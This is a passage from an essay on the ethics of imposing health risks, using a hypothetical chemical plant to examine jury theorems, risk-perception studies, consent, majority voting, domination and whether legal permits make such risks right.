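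In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often a majority would be right if each voter were right more than half the time. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) gives the example of three jurors who decide independently, each with a 60% chance of reaching the correct verdict. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The total chance of a correct majority is 64.8%, so the majority is a little more reliable than any one juror. With 25 such jurors, the chance rises to 84.6%.

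Suppose an odd number of people, n, are each independently right with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. The majority's chance of being right is the sum of these chances for every k above n/2.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
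|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 49% | 42% | 26% |
| 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

The top row looks very favorable to the owner. If residents are even slightly better than a coin flip at judging whether a risk is acceptable, the majority in a survey of 1,001 of them will almost always be right, but it will almost always be wrong if they are slightly worse.

To use the theorem, the owner has to know whether each resident is more or less than 50% likely to be right. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest working backwards from the result. In a large group of independent and equally competent people, the share who choose the right answer will be close to each person's chance of being right. So if 70% of residents call the plant's risk acceptable, either each is about 70% likely to be right and the risk is acceptable, or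 each is about 30% likely to be right and it isn't. Someone who generally trusts other people's judgment will find the first more likely, and will have more confidence in a majority of 70% than in one of 50.1%. But sometimes there is good reason to believe the second. Few people can picture a risk of 1 in 100,000, and most would struggle to say how it adds up over a lifetime.

#### Is there anything to be right about?

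The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the controversial philosophical premise of all such theorems. Many people who accept that there is a fact about how many residents the fumes will kill doubt that there is a fact about whether the deaths are acceptable. According to the entry, the theorem doesn't need moral facts to be eternal or independent of human beings. A standard that a society had constructed before the vote would do. But an owner who says that this survey creates the standard can't also use the theorem, because there would be nothing for the respondents to get right or wrong.

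People may also be good at judging a general question, such as whether a town should tolerate some risk from industry, but poor at judging a specific one, such as whether the right limit is 1 in 100,000. An exact number is easy to get wrong because the evidence usually fits nearby numbers equally well. A large majority's belief that some risk is acceptable is therefore weak evidence that the plant's particular level of risk is acceptable.

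#### What a shared source does

Condorcet's figures depend on people's mistakes being independent, so that one resident's error tends to cancel out another's. Keeping answers secret doesn't guarantee this. If all the residents learned about the fumes from the same newspaper, a mistake in it will push them all in the same direction, even if they never speak to each other.

Suppose the town gets its information from a single report by the plant's engineers. The report has an 80% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each resident has a 60% chance of judging the risk correctly; if it is misleading, each has only a 35% chance. Overall, a resident is right 55% of the time, as in the top row of the table. But a majority of 101 is now right about 78% of the time, not 84%, and a majority of 1,001 is right 80% of the time, not 99.9%. Surveying the whole town wouldn't raise that figure, because the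 report would still have a 20% chance of misleading everyone who read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that even a huge group can be no more reliable than the information its members share.

Goodin and Estlund think a lopsided vote can be a warning of this. In 1964 the US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution with only two votes against, and President Johnson used it to escalate the war in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund doubt that senators were good enough, or bad enough, at judging such questions to agree so widely on their own. More likely, nearly all of them were relying on what Johnson had told them, which was false. So if 98% of residents accept the plant, it's worth checking where they got their information about it.

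A town meeting can make each person a better judge by telling them things they didn't know, but it also gives people more sources in common, so their mistakes become more alike. Discussion usually helps, according to the encyclopedia entry, though it can also spread bad evidence or let a confident speaker sway everyone. A meeting is much more useful when the residents' own scientist is there to answer the engineers.

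#### What self-interest does

Suppose the plant's risk is unacceptable, and that 91 of the 1,001 people in the survey work at the plant and will call it acceptable whatever the truth is. The other 910 are each right 55% of the time. On average, 500.5 of them will call the risk unacceptable, which is exactly half of the sample. With one biased respondent in 11, the chance that the majority is right falls from 99.9% to about 50%. If 200 respondents work at the plant, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

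Bias like this can often be detected. Goodin and Estlund imagine a vote on a racially charged issue that splits 90 to 10, in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black. Before concluding that the voters are 90% accurate, anyone would want to check whether they had simply voted by race. For the plant, the equivalent check is to compare the survey with a map of the town. If 70% of residents live upwind of the chimney and 70% call the risk acceptable, they may have answered according to which side of the chimney they live on.

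A defender of the survey could say that people are entitled to consider their own interests, and that if each person judges those interests correctly, the majority answer will show what is good for most people. That may be so, and a town sometimes needs to know it. But the residents who object can accept that the plant benefits most of the town and still deny that this makes it acceptable to put them at risk.

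### What studies of the public have found

The owner's survey is imaginary, but researchers have spent more than fifty years studying which risks people accept and how they feel about trading lives for money.

#### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records instead of a survey to infer what risks the public accepted. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances between benefits and risks by trial and error, and that the records would show them. He estimated the deaths and benefits from several activities, plotted them, and concluded that the public was willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought that the risk people accepted rose with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk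 acceptable.

The figure of 1,000, which people still cite, rests on thin data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own numbers. His line for involuntary risks rested on four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. When Otway and Cohen left that point out, they found that involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risk. The two lines crossed, so no single number could describe the gap between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave only about $100.

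Otway and Cohen still thought that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly in 1978, most of the differences between risks were explained by how much people dreaded them and how uncertain they seemed. Almost forty years later, American respondents ranked the risks in nearly the same way, but whether a risk was voluntary mattered more to them. None of this helps the owner, because the residents didn't choose the fumes and can't avoid them.

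A deeper problem with inferring acceptance from accident records is that people don't always stay exposed to a risk willingly. Someone who keeps skiing after learning the danger has shown some willingness to take it, but someone who keeps living near a power station may just be unable to afford to move. If Starr's method were sound for imposed risks, any company could make its pollution acceptable by imposing it on people for long enough.

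#### Taboo trade-offs

When researchers ask people about exchanging lives for money, many disapprove and also get angry that anyone considered it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls such exchanges taboo trade-offs because they put a price on something a community treats as sacred.

The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who would otherwise die, or use the money for better equipment and for salaries to attract good doctors. In others, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy or agonised over it. They used participants' answers to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

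People judged Robert more harshly when he chose the hospital's other needs over Johnny (an average score of 5.41) than when he chose the other child (3.81), though Johnny died in both versions. They judged him more favourably if he thought hard about the choice between two children, but less favourably if he thought hard about the money, even when he made the choice they wanted. His score was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he did so after long thought.

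This is fairly weak evidence that most people reject the owner's reasoning, though the residents could cite it. Better equipment and better doctors save children too, though nobody can tell which ones, so if Robert chose the hospital, he may have saved more lives than he lost. The participants seem to have reacted more to the mention of money than to what the money would do. If even thinking about weighing lives against money were wrong, it would also be wrong to set a speed limit or a hospital budget.

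In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. There were only 12 libertarians, but the result shows how easily an owner could get a favourable survey by choosing where to hold it.

People's refusals may also be less firm than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied people who say that no economic gain could justify some harm, such as clear-cutting an old forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on these views. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose that people evolved to strike compromises between conflicting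 moral values because a compromise often served our ancestors better than satisfying one value completely. If they are right, ordinary moral judgment is more orderly than the outrage scores suggest. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, as they would be if someone always valued poor residents' lives half as much as rich residents' lives.

#### What the Dutch would pay

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the taboo in euros. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, they asked 708 people in the Netherlands to choose repeatedly between health insurance policies that differed only in the monthly premium and the number of patients who would die because the insurance didn't cover their treatment.

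Researchers usually analyse such choices by giving each death and each euro a fixed weight. Smeele and colleagues found that their model fitted the answers better when they added a penalty for any option that saved money by letting more patients die. In their model, people would pay €0.57 a month to save 1,000 lives, but €20.26 a month to avoid choosing a policy that cut premiums below their current level by letting more patients die. The penalty weighed as much as about 35,000 deaths. Respondents seem to have cared a great deal about not being the kind of person who makes this trade, and much less about how many people died.

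Without the penalty, the same answers implied that people would pay €1.98 to save 1,000 lives, about three and a half times as much. So an analyst's choice of model can change what people appear to believe. The averages also hide large differences between groups. People in one group would pay only €0.17 a month to save 1,000 lives, while those in another would pay €2.98. In a second experiment, where 691 people faced a choice about organ transplants, there was no clear penalty in the sample as a whole.

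The €20.26 is the price the Dutch respondents put on their own discomfort at making the trade. In the town, the owner makes the trade, so the figure doesn't give either side a very good argument. An owner could argue that regulators should ignore it because it reflects discomfort and doesn't save anyone. The residents could answer that it comes to about €240 a year each, more than the $150 per resident that the filter costs.

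#### Jurors who punish the calculation

The studies most similar to the plant case concern companies. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) described a car accident to almost 500 jury-eligible people, varying whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risks. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed safety against cost. Another abstract of the paper makes the weaker claim that even a sound analysis did not reduce the chance of punitive damages. In both accounts, companies that put a higher value on life in their analysis received larger penalties, apparently because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point.

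*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002) reports later experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost. How much they awarded depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. They also couldn't or wouldn't follow instructions designed to make them judge as an economist would.

These results count against an owner who appeals to majority belief, since people with no stake in the matter seem to dislike what the owner is doing. But they are a poor guide to what is right. It makes no sense to punish a company more for valuing its customers' lives at $14 million than for valuing them at $1 million. The jurors may also have shared a misleading source. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds their hostility unsurprising after the Ford Pinto controversy. He repeats the popular version of that story, which Gary Schwartz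 had shown to be largely a myth.

Researchers disagree about how well mock jurors represent real ones. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar argues that researchers who draw conclusions about punitive damages from such experiments make errors and overreach. Viscusi's participants each considered a short scenario, while real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and argue with one another before they decide.

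#### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is by far the largest study of whose life people would save. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom the car should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the website had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to save people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied by region. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young, educated men.

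In 2020 some of the same researchers published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. On average, 81% approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but only 51% approved of pushing someone in front of it. People in every country ranked the three cases in the same order.

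This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring what humanity agrees on. Most people would sacrifice one person to save five, but that doesn't show they would let the plant's owner risk a life for profit. Nobody in these stories makes any money, and the driver or bystander can only choose who dies, whereas the owner can prevent the death by buying a filter.

### Reading the owner's survey

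It helps to compare who gained and who bore the risk in each study.

| Study | Who gained | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starr | Users of a technology and society in general | Often the same people |
| Tetlock and colleagues, hospital story | A hospital and its other patients | One named child |
| Smeele and colleagues, insurance | Everyone who pays premiums | Patients, who also pay premiums |
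| Viscusi | A car manufacturer, and perhaps its customers | People on the road |
| Moral Machine | Whoever the car spared | Passengers and pedestrians |

None of them asked whether a company may put strangers at risk to save money when it could remove the risk. Viscusi's scenarios come closest, and they produced the most hostile answers. An owner who cites research on what people accept is usually citing answers to a different question, such as whether they would take a similar risk themselves or whether industry is good for the country.

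The wording of the owner's own survey also needs checking. "Do you support the plant, which employs 500 of your neighbours?" and "Should the owner save $15 million a year by exposing you to fumes that kill one person a year?" describe the same plant. If 70% say yes to the first and 20% say yes to the second, the residents have no settled opinion for the owner to cite. Changing the options could also change the result. People are much more willing to accept some deaths for a benefit when every option involves deaths than when they could avoid the harm completely. A survey that offered only two weak filters, without mentioning that a better one would remove the risk, would make the town look more tolerant of the risk than it is.

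Residents can also write loaded questions. They could describe a child with cancer, leave out the odds, and get 90% of the country to condemn the plant. Whichever side pays for the survey, the way to test the result is to ask the question again in the other side's words and see how many people change their answer.

Respondents' own interests also affect how much their answers show. Employees, shopkeepers who sell to them and homeowners upwind all gain from the plant while other people breathe most of the fumes. Their support is good evidence that the plant is useful to them, but weak evidence that it is right to put others at risk. The opposition of people next to the chimney is also weak evidence, because they would gain from a filter that somebody else paid for. An answer against a group's own interest would be more informative, and the owner would find it hard to dismiss a vote against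 the plant by its own workers.

A better survey would use respondents from another town, who neither work for the owner nor breathe the fumes. They would see the emissions data and the cost of the filter, and hear from the owner's engineers and the residents' scientist. They would then answer separately, half of them reading the owner's wording of the question and half the residents'. If 70% still called the risk acceptable, the residents would have a reason to doubt their own view, but not to think that anyone had agreed to the risk on their behalf.

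## Checking whether consent or a vote has authorised the risk

A resident who finds that survey persuasive still hasn't agreed to bear the risk, just as someone can approve of airports but object to a runway behind their house. Saner (1982) used this point against cost-benefit analysis in *Imposed Risk Controversies*.

Consent is an act by which one person releases another from a duty. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. One repairman can stop the leak, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting means ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights. But if the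 repairman hears all this and offers to go, it is much harder to say that the manager wrongs him by letting him do it, even though the expected deaths are the same.

### What valid consent needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that valid consent in medicine must be informed, voluntary and given by someone able to make the decision. It also notes that people consent to an act under a particular description. A resident who signs a form about "routine emissions" hasn't consented to fumes that kill one person a year on average. The owner would have to tell her the annual and lifetime risks, and that a filter would remove them.

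She also needs a real chance to refuse. If the plant will run unfiltered whatever she answers, her signature shows only that the owner notified her. An employee who expects to lose her job for saying no has hardly more of a choice.

How much she has to understand is less clear. The encyclopedia entry discusses a patient who gets a simple explanation and doesn't bother to follow it. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and an owner who sent everyone a clear leaflet could reasonably argue that this covers a resident who signed without reading it. But the resident has to have signed, because someone who neither read the leaflet nor replied hasn't given consent of any kind.

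Refusals don't have to meet the same standards. If a competent patient turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, doctors still may not operate on him by force. They can only explain again. So the owner can't override a resident's refusal by showing that she thinks the fumes are ten times deadlier than they are. A patient can also change her mind after agreeing repeatedly. If a resident does the same, the plant can't stop sending fumes to her house while still sending them next door.

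Valid consent from one resident gives the owner a liberty only towards her, and only for the fumes she agreed to.

### Tacit consent by living nearby

The owner may say that nobody needs to sign anything, because people who dislike the fumes can leave. Locke argued similarly that anyone who uses a government's territory, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws.

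Silence can express consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a company's board that he is moving its next meeting and asks for objections. If nobody objects, the members have agreed to the new time. Their silence counts as consent because they know he is asking for their agreement, have time to object, and can do so easily and without much harm to themselves. Living near a chimney meets none of these conditions. Nobody asked the residents whether they agreed, so staying doesn't express consent, and the only way to "object" is to sell their homes and leave.

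David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice to leave his country. He compared treating such a person's staying as consent to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea. Moving to another town is much easier than leaving a country or a ship at sea, and a rich resident with a second home has less of an excuse for staying than Hume's artisan. But staying is the weakest evidence of consent for the residents who can least afford to move.

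It also matters who arrived first. Saner rejects, for three reasons, the argument that residents who were there before the plant should have foreseen that some factory would open. Foreseeing what other people will build is harder than it looks in hindsight. A rule that residents must foresee such things would also invite extortion, since anyone could threaten to start something dangerous and demand payment not to. And a cautious homeowner would have to buy up rights over a huge area.

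The owner of a working plant has a stronger case against someone who moves in next door knowing about the fumes. Saner accepts that, strictly speaking, nobody has imposed the risk on her. But the owner did impose it on whoever sold her the house, and Saner sees no reason why the seller shouldn't pass on the right to object along with the house. Otherwise the owner would gradually become free to pollute as people died or moved away, without asking anybody.

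### Consent through wages and house prices

An economist might answer that the newcomer was compensated for the fumes, because she paid less for the house. Suppose she moves in with a husband and a child. At $140 each, the family's safety is worth $420 a year, and losing that permanently is equivalent to losing $14,000 today at a 3% discount rate. If the market works well, the house should sell for about $14,000 less than the same house in clean air.

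The seller bears that loss. The plant's owner has paid nothing to either of them, so the discount can't be the owner's payment for permission. If the owner then fitted a filter, the buyer would get a $14,000 windfall. That might be a reason for her to share the gain with the seller, but it isn't a reason for the owner to go on emitting the fumes.

Wages are a better argument for consent, but they apply to fewer people. The plant's workers deal directly with the owner, who pays them the extra wage. If they know the danger and could get other work, they have probably consented to the risks of the job. Saner doesn't count risks that come with a job as imposed. But paying a worker doesn't secure the consent of the family next door, and the wage doesn't obviously cover what the worker breathes at home at night.

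### Consent that nobody gave

When nobody has consented, the owner can argue that people would have. Surgeons rightly reason this way about an unconscious patient who needs an operation, because they can't ask the patient. But the owner can ask the residents, and they have requested a filter.

Philosophers also use hypothetical consent to ask what people would accept in a fair situation that never existed. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Here, the owner and the 100,000 residents would choose a rule before knowing who will own the plant. Leaving out the filter brings in about $150 a head and costs about $140 a head in safety, so someone who cared only about the average amount of money would allow it. Someone who gave priority to the worst position they might end up in would refuse, because they might be the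 resident who dies.

Hansson thinks this difficulty is general. In his view, the debate that followed Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* showed that we can't expect everyone in such a situation to follow the same rule for choosing under risk. A theorist can get a unanimous answer by giving all the imaginary people the same rule, but then the rule determines the answer and their consent adds nothing. That seems right about the plant, where the first chooser just repeats the cost-benefit analysis.

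#### Estlund's normative consent

The philosopher David Estlund makes a more unusual proposal in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). He starts from the fact that, as already seen in medicine, a "yes" can be void, for example because someone forced it, but a "no" always seems to count. He asks why a "no" can't be void too.

In Estlund's example, a flight attendant organising help for the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong, and that it would be absurd if Joe could escape any duty to obey her just by being despicable. He concludes that Joe is under her authority as if he had agreed, and calls this normative consent. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be slightly wiser to secure fresh water first, he should still fetch the bandages.

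An owner who claims that the residents' refusal doesn't count because they ought to agree would first have to show that refusing is wrong. Refusing might be wrong if the region's drinking water depended on running the plant unfiltered, but it is hard to see what is wrong with refusing to risk death so that somebody else can save the price of a filter.

A refusal is often still binding even when it is wrong to refuse. If you have lent me your car several times and now want mine to go to the cinema, Estlund thinks I would be wrong to say no, but you still may not take it. The same is true, more obviously, of sex. But if my roommate never lets me play the stereo, I am eventually entitled to play it anyway. Estlund admits that he has no rule for telling these cases apart, but he points out that voiding Joe's refusal only gives Joe a duty, and doesn't permit anyone to interfere with his body or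 property. The fumes enter people's bodies. The owner could compare them to the stereo, but that comparison leaves out the risk of death.

Normative consent is more useful to the town. Estlund applies it to a state that collects taxes for defence and makes an honest but imperfect effort to share the burden fairly. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse such a state's authority, so people have to pay even when their share is not quite fair. A council could make the same argument for emission limits. The owner would then have a duty to obey an ordinance requiring the filter, even if the council had slightly overestimated the filter's value.

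Not everyone accepts this as a kind of consent. Edmundson (2011) grants that consent has virtues in everyday dealings, but argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, can't claim enough of those virtues to justify political obligation. If the owner is bound whatever the owner says, the duty depends little on the owner's will. That may not matter to the council, provided the duty is real.

### The veto problem

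The remaining option is to get actual consent from everyone. Suppose the owner makes such a good offer that each resident has only a 0.1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average, 100 of the 100,000 residents would still refuse, and the chance that all of them agree is 0.999^100,000, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if each resident's chance of refusing were only 1 in 100,000, the chance that everyone agreed would be about 37%.

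Some who refuse may simply want more money. The last resident to sign could hold out for nearly all of the $1 million a year the owner would have left after paying everyone $140.

Hansson concludes that actual consent isn't a realistic test in a complex society. If it were required, you could veto my driving through your town, I could veto your heating your house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Steigleder cites Samuel Scheffler's essay "The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity" (1985) on the similar paralysis that an unqualified right against risk would cause. If so, consent can't be the only way to make a risk legitimate.

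Hansson's point about driving helps the owner less than it seems to. A veto on driving would leave people with no way to drive, because nobody can make a car that puts no one at risk, but if residents veto the fumes, the owner can still make chemicals with a filter. The residents can therefore agree with Hansson about driving and still insist that the fumes require their consent, since refusing it would cost the owner money without causing a stalemate.

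Saner proposes that anyone should be able to veto an activity that gives them about a 1 in 100,000 or greater chance of serious injury each year, and that nobody should be able to veto one below 1 in 10 million. Around 1 in a million, the two sides should compromise. The plant's risk is right at the level where any one resident could stop it. Like all thresholds, Saner's can let small risks add up, since a thousand separate activities at 1 in 10 million would together give a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury every year. But a veto needn't lead to paralysis if it applies only to larger risks.

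Planners and engineers have also sought informed consent from the affected community as a group. In medicine, informed consent protects patients because each can refuse a treatment even if every doctor recommends it. Individuals lose that veto when 60,000 people can consent on behalf of the other 40,000. The group procedure is therefore a vote, and the owner should defend it as a vote rather than as informed consent. The procedure also tends to present people with a finished proposal, so they can accept or reject the unfiltered plant but can't ask for a cheaper filter.

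### What a majority can authorise

MacLean (1986) observes in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* that working out what counts as consent when opinions are divided is a deep problem for any democracy. Locke's solution was that people who form a community agree to be bound by its majority. He argued that a single body has to move one way, and must go "whither the greater force carries it". If it needed unanimity, it could hardly ever act, because illness and business keep some people away and the rest have different opinions and interests.

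Locke's image of force is better at explaining who would win a fight than who has the right to decide. The majority's authority comes from an agreement, and Locke's argument requires everyone to have made it. *On Estlund's democratic authority* objects that most people supposedly under a state's authority haven't consented to anything relevant.

Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule without relying on that agreement. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he starts from the fact that people who need a common decision disagree about what it should be, including about what rights people have. He argues that majority voting gives each person's view as much weight as it can have while everyone's view counts equally. Thomas Christiano argues similarly in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people judge others' interests badly and tend to favour their own, the way to treat them publicly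 as equals is to give them an equal say.

A vote has a standing that a survey lacks, because people who vote know they are settling the matter, and those who lose had the same chance as anyone to win. If the town voted to let the plant run unfiltered for five years, the owner could say for the first time that someone else had made the decision.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as trumps, meaning that a benefit to the community as a whole isn't enough to defeat them. On his view, if the residents have a right against the fumes, a vote can't remove it merely because most people would gain. Waldron replies that somebody still has to decide whether they have the right, and that if the question goes to a court, the judges will also settle it by voting.

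Waldron is right that calling something a trump doesn't show who holds it. But his argument is strongest when the voters share the burden they are deciding about. Suppose the wind blows all the fumes over the 10,000 people on the east side, so each of them faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and everyone else faces none. The owner offers every resident $50 a year, $5 million in total, and keeps the other $10 million. The 90,000 people on the west side vote yes. Each east-sider then gets $50 for a risk worth $1,400 at $14 million a life.

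In a 2006 article against judicial review, Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. Losing is part of living with people who disagree when the two groups are mixed together, but the complaint about majority tyranny is much more serious when they are the same people, as on the east side. Christiano also thinks a majority's authority weakens when one group loses on nearly everything. The same thing can happen on a national scale, because local fumes bother too few voters to decide a national election. Morag Levine (1994) notes that regulation in the United States had been much less successful with local concentrations of toxic air contaminants than with widespread pollutants such as lead.

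The case for letting a vote authorise the risk is strongest when the fumes reach everyone about equally and everyone gets a share of the savings. If the owner offered each resident $145 a year and 60% voted to accept, the other 40% would have fairly lost a vote on a shared burden, which is how most towns get their speed limits. Without the payment, the 60% would be giving the owner a gift. People may give up their own safety, but it is less clear that they may give up their neighbours', and on Locke's view they can't give anyone an arbitrary power over other people's lives that they don't have themselves.

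### People without a vote

Children make up a fifth of the town, so only 80,000 residents can vote. A majority can be as small as 40,001, about 40% of the people who breathe the fumes. Their exclusion matters more for pollution than for most subjects because children, along with minorities, poor people and blue-collar workers, bear the brunt of the deaths it causes, according to Shrader-Frechette (2007). Children's organs are still developing, and they lack many of the defences that adults have.

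Most parents probably vote with their children in mind. But a parent who votes for the plant because it employs her is also accepting a risk to her child's lungs, and American research rules limit the risks parents can accept for a child. People without children also vote on the risk to other people's children.

If the fumes cross a river into another country, even the adults there get no vote. The town can't fix this by running its own ballot carefully. It could ask the foreign town to vote separately, with each town able to refuse. This brings back the veto, but it is manageable because there are now two parties instead of 100,000.

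If the fumes poison the soil for a century, most of the people exposed won't be born until after the vote, so no one can ask for their consent. The owner might claim that they would consent because they will inherit a richer town. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks such appeals are confused in the debate over altering genes that people pass on to their descendants. He concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. If he is right, the owner can't claim future people's permission, the residents can't object that it is missing, and both sides have to argue about what the poison will do to those people.

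### Unchecked power over other people's safety

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the company's test. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the case in *Dominating Risk Impositions* to argue that some risks are wrong because of the power they involve, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

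Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it, so whoever holds it can use it at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that imposing a risk is dominating when it makes people's safety depend on arbitrary power. In Chandler, the companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid California's stricter rules, and no law required them to consult the residents.

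The plant's owner has decided alone to do without the filter. On this account, the residents have a complaint even in years when the fumes kill nobody. They would still have one if the owner fitted the filter but could remove it whenever money was short. Paying them $140 each wouldn't resolve the complaint, since they would still depend on what the owner chose to do next.

The account may cover too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that even this may involve some domination, but that other considerations, such as the benefits of letting people play, often outweigh it. Their reply brings back some weighing of risks against benefits, and the owner will want to weigh them too. The account also covers too little, because Pettit's idea of freedom is about relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept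 that endangering a baby may be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. So the account can't cover children, whom voting also leaves out.

If the problem is unchecked power, checks might solve it without signed consent from all 100,000 people. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest letting the people at risk take part in the decision, so that they can contest it, make their own proposals and hold whoever imposes the risk to account. For the plant, this could mean a council with independent emissions data and the power to require the filter at any time, and a permit that lapses unless the council renews it.

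The checks would have to work before anyone dies. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor check when no family can prove which cancers the fumes caused, because the owner can then act with impunity. The people most exposed also need some control over whoever does the checking. If the council answers only to the west side, the east side is still dependent, but on 90,000 neighbours instead of one owner.

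If those conditions are met, accountability could replace individual consent as an answer to the charge of domination, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of harm. Suppose a council reviewed the plant honestly every year and kept allowing it to run unfiltered. The residents would be free from the owner's whims, but the fumes would still kill about one of them a year, and the council would have to give them a reason for allowing it.

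## Testing an appeal to legality

A permit can be morally useful, but hardly any legal philosopher thinks it can make running the plant right. An owner whose permit the council keeps renewing may feel that explaining the permit is the council's job. The owner treats the permit as making the plant right when saying, "I obey the law. If people want a filter, they can vote for one."

### Why legal permission doesn't make an act right

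Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a wicked law is still a law. Legal positivists think it is. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the positivist H. L. A. Hart argued that a law can be valid without meeting any moral demand. The plant's permit is valid if the right officials issued it under the right statute, however many people the fumes kill. Hart liked this view partly because someone who has established that a rule is law still has to ask whether it is too wicked to obey. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz held that lawyers can identify the law without any moral argument, and that people have no general duty to obey it even in a reasonably just society. If officials can establish that the permit is valid without asking whether the fumes are morally acceptable, its validity can't show that the fumes are acceptable.

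Natural lawyers start from the opposite view of law and reach the same conclusion. Aquinas called unjust laws acts of violence rather than laws. On that view, the owner has to show that the permit is just before claiming the law's full authority for it, so the owner can't use the permit to prove that releasing the fumes is just. Aquinas also thought that human law should forbid mainly the serious vices, especially those that hurt others, so even a good legislature would leave some wrongs legal.

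Thomson (1990) points out that it is all too easy to imagine a legal system that gives Jews or black people no right not to be killed, and calls such a system "grossly defective". The criticism makes sense only if people have that right before any law recognises it.

Suppose the plant's chimney stands just east of a state border, and only the eastern state requires filters. The owner could make the unfiltered fumes legal by rebuilding the chimney 100 metres to the west, but the same residents would still breathe them. It's hard to see how the move could answer their complaint.

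### The right to do wrong

A legal right often protects people from interference. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), Jeremy Waldron imagines someone who wins a lottery, spends the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Many people would call this wrong but also say that nobody may take the money away. Waldron rejects the explanation that the winner only seems to have a right, or only seems to do wrong. According to a course outline from Pomona College, he is persuasive because the rights in his examples look genuine.

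*Defending the right to do wrong* bases such rights on personal autonomy, because people can't lead lives of their own if others force them to make the right choice every time. But such a right doesn't justify the choice it protects, so the owner can't conclude "I am justified" from "the permit means you can't stop me".

Autonomy is also a poor reason to protect the owner's choice. The lottery winner is deciding how to live and takes nothing that already belonged to anyone else, whereas the owner is deciding what other people breathe, and a resident who dies of the fumes loses every later choice. *Defending the right to do wrong* itself accepts that some objections limit how often and how strongly autonomy supports such rights.

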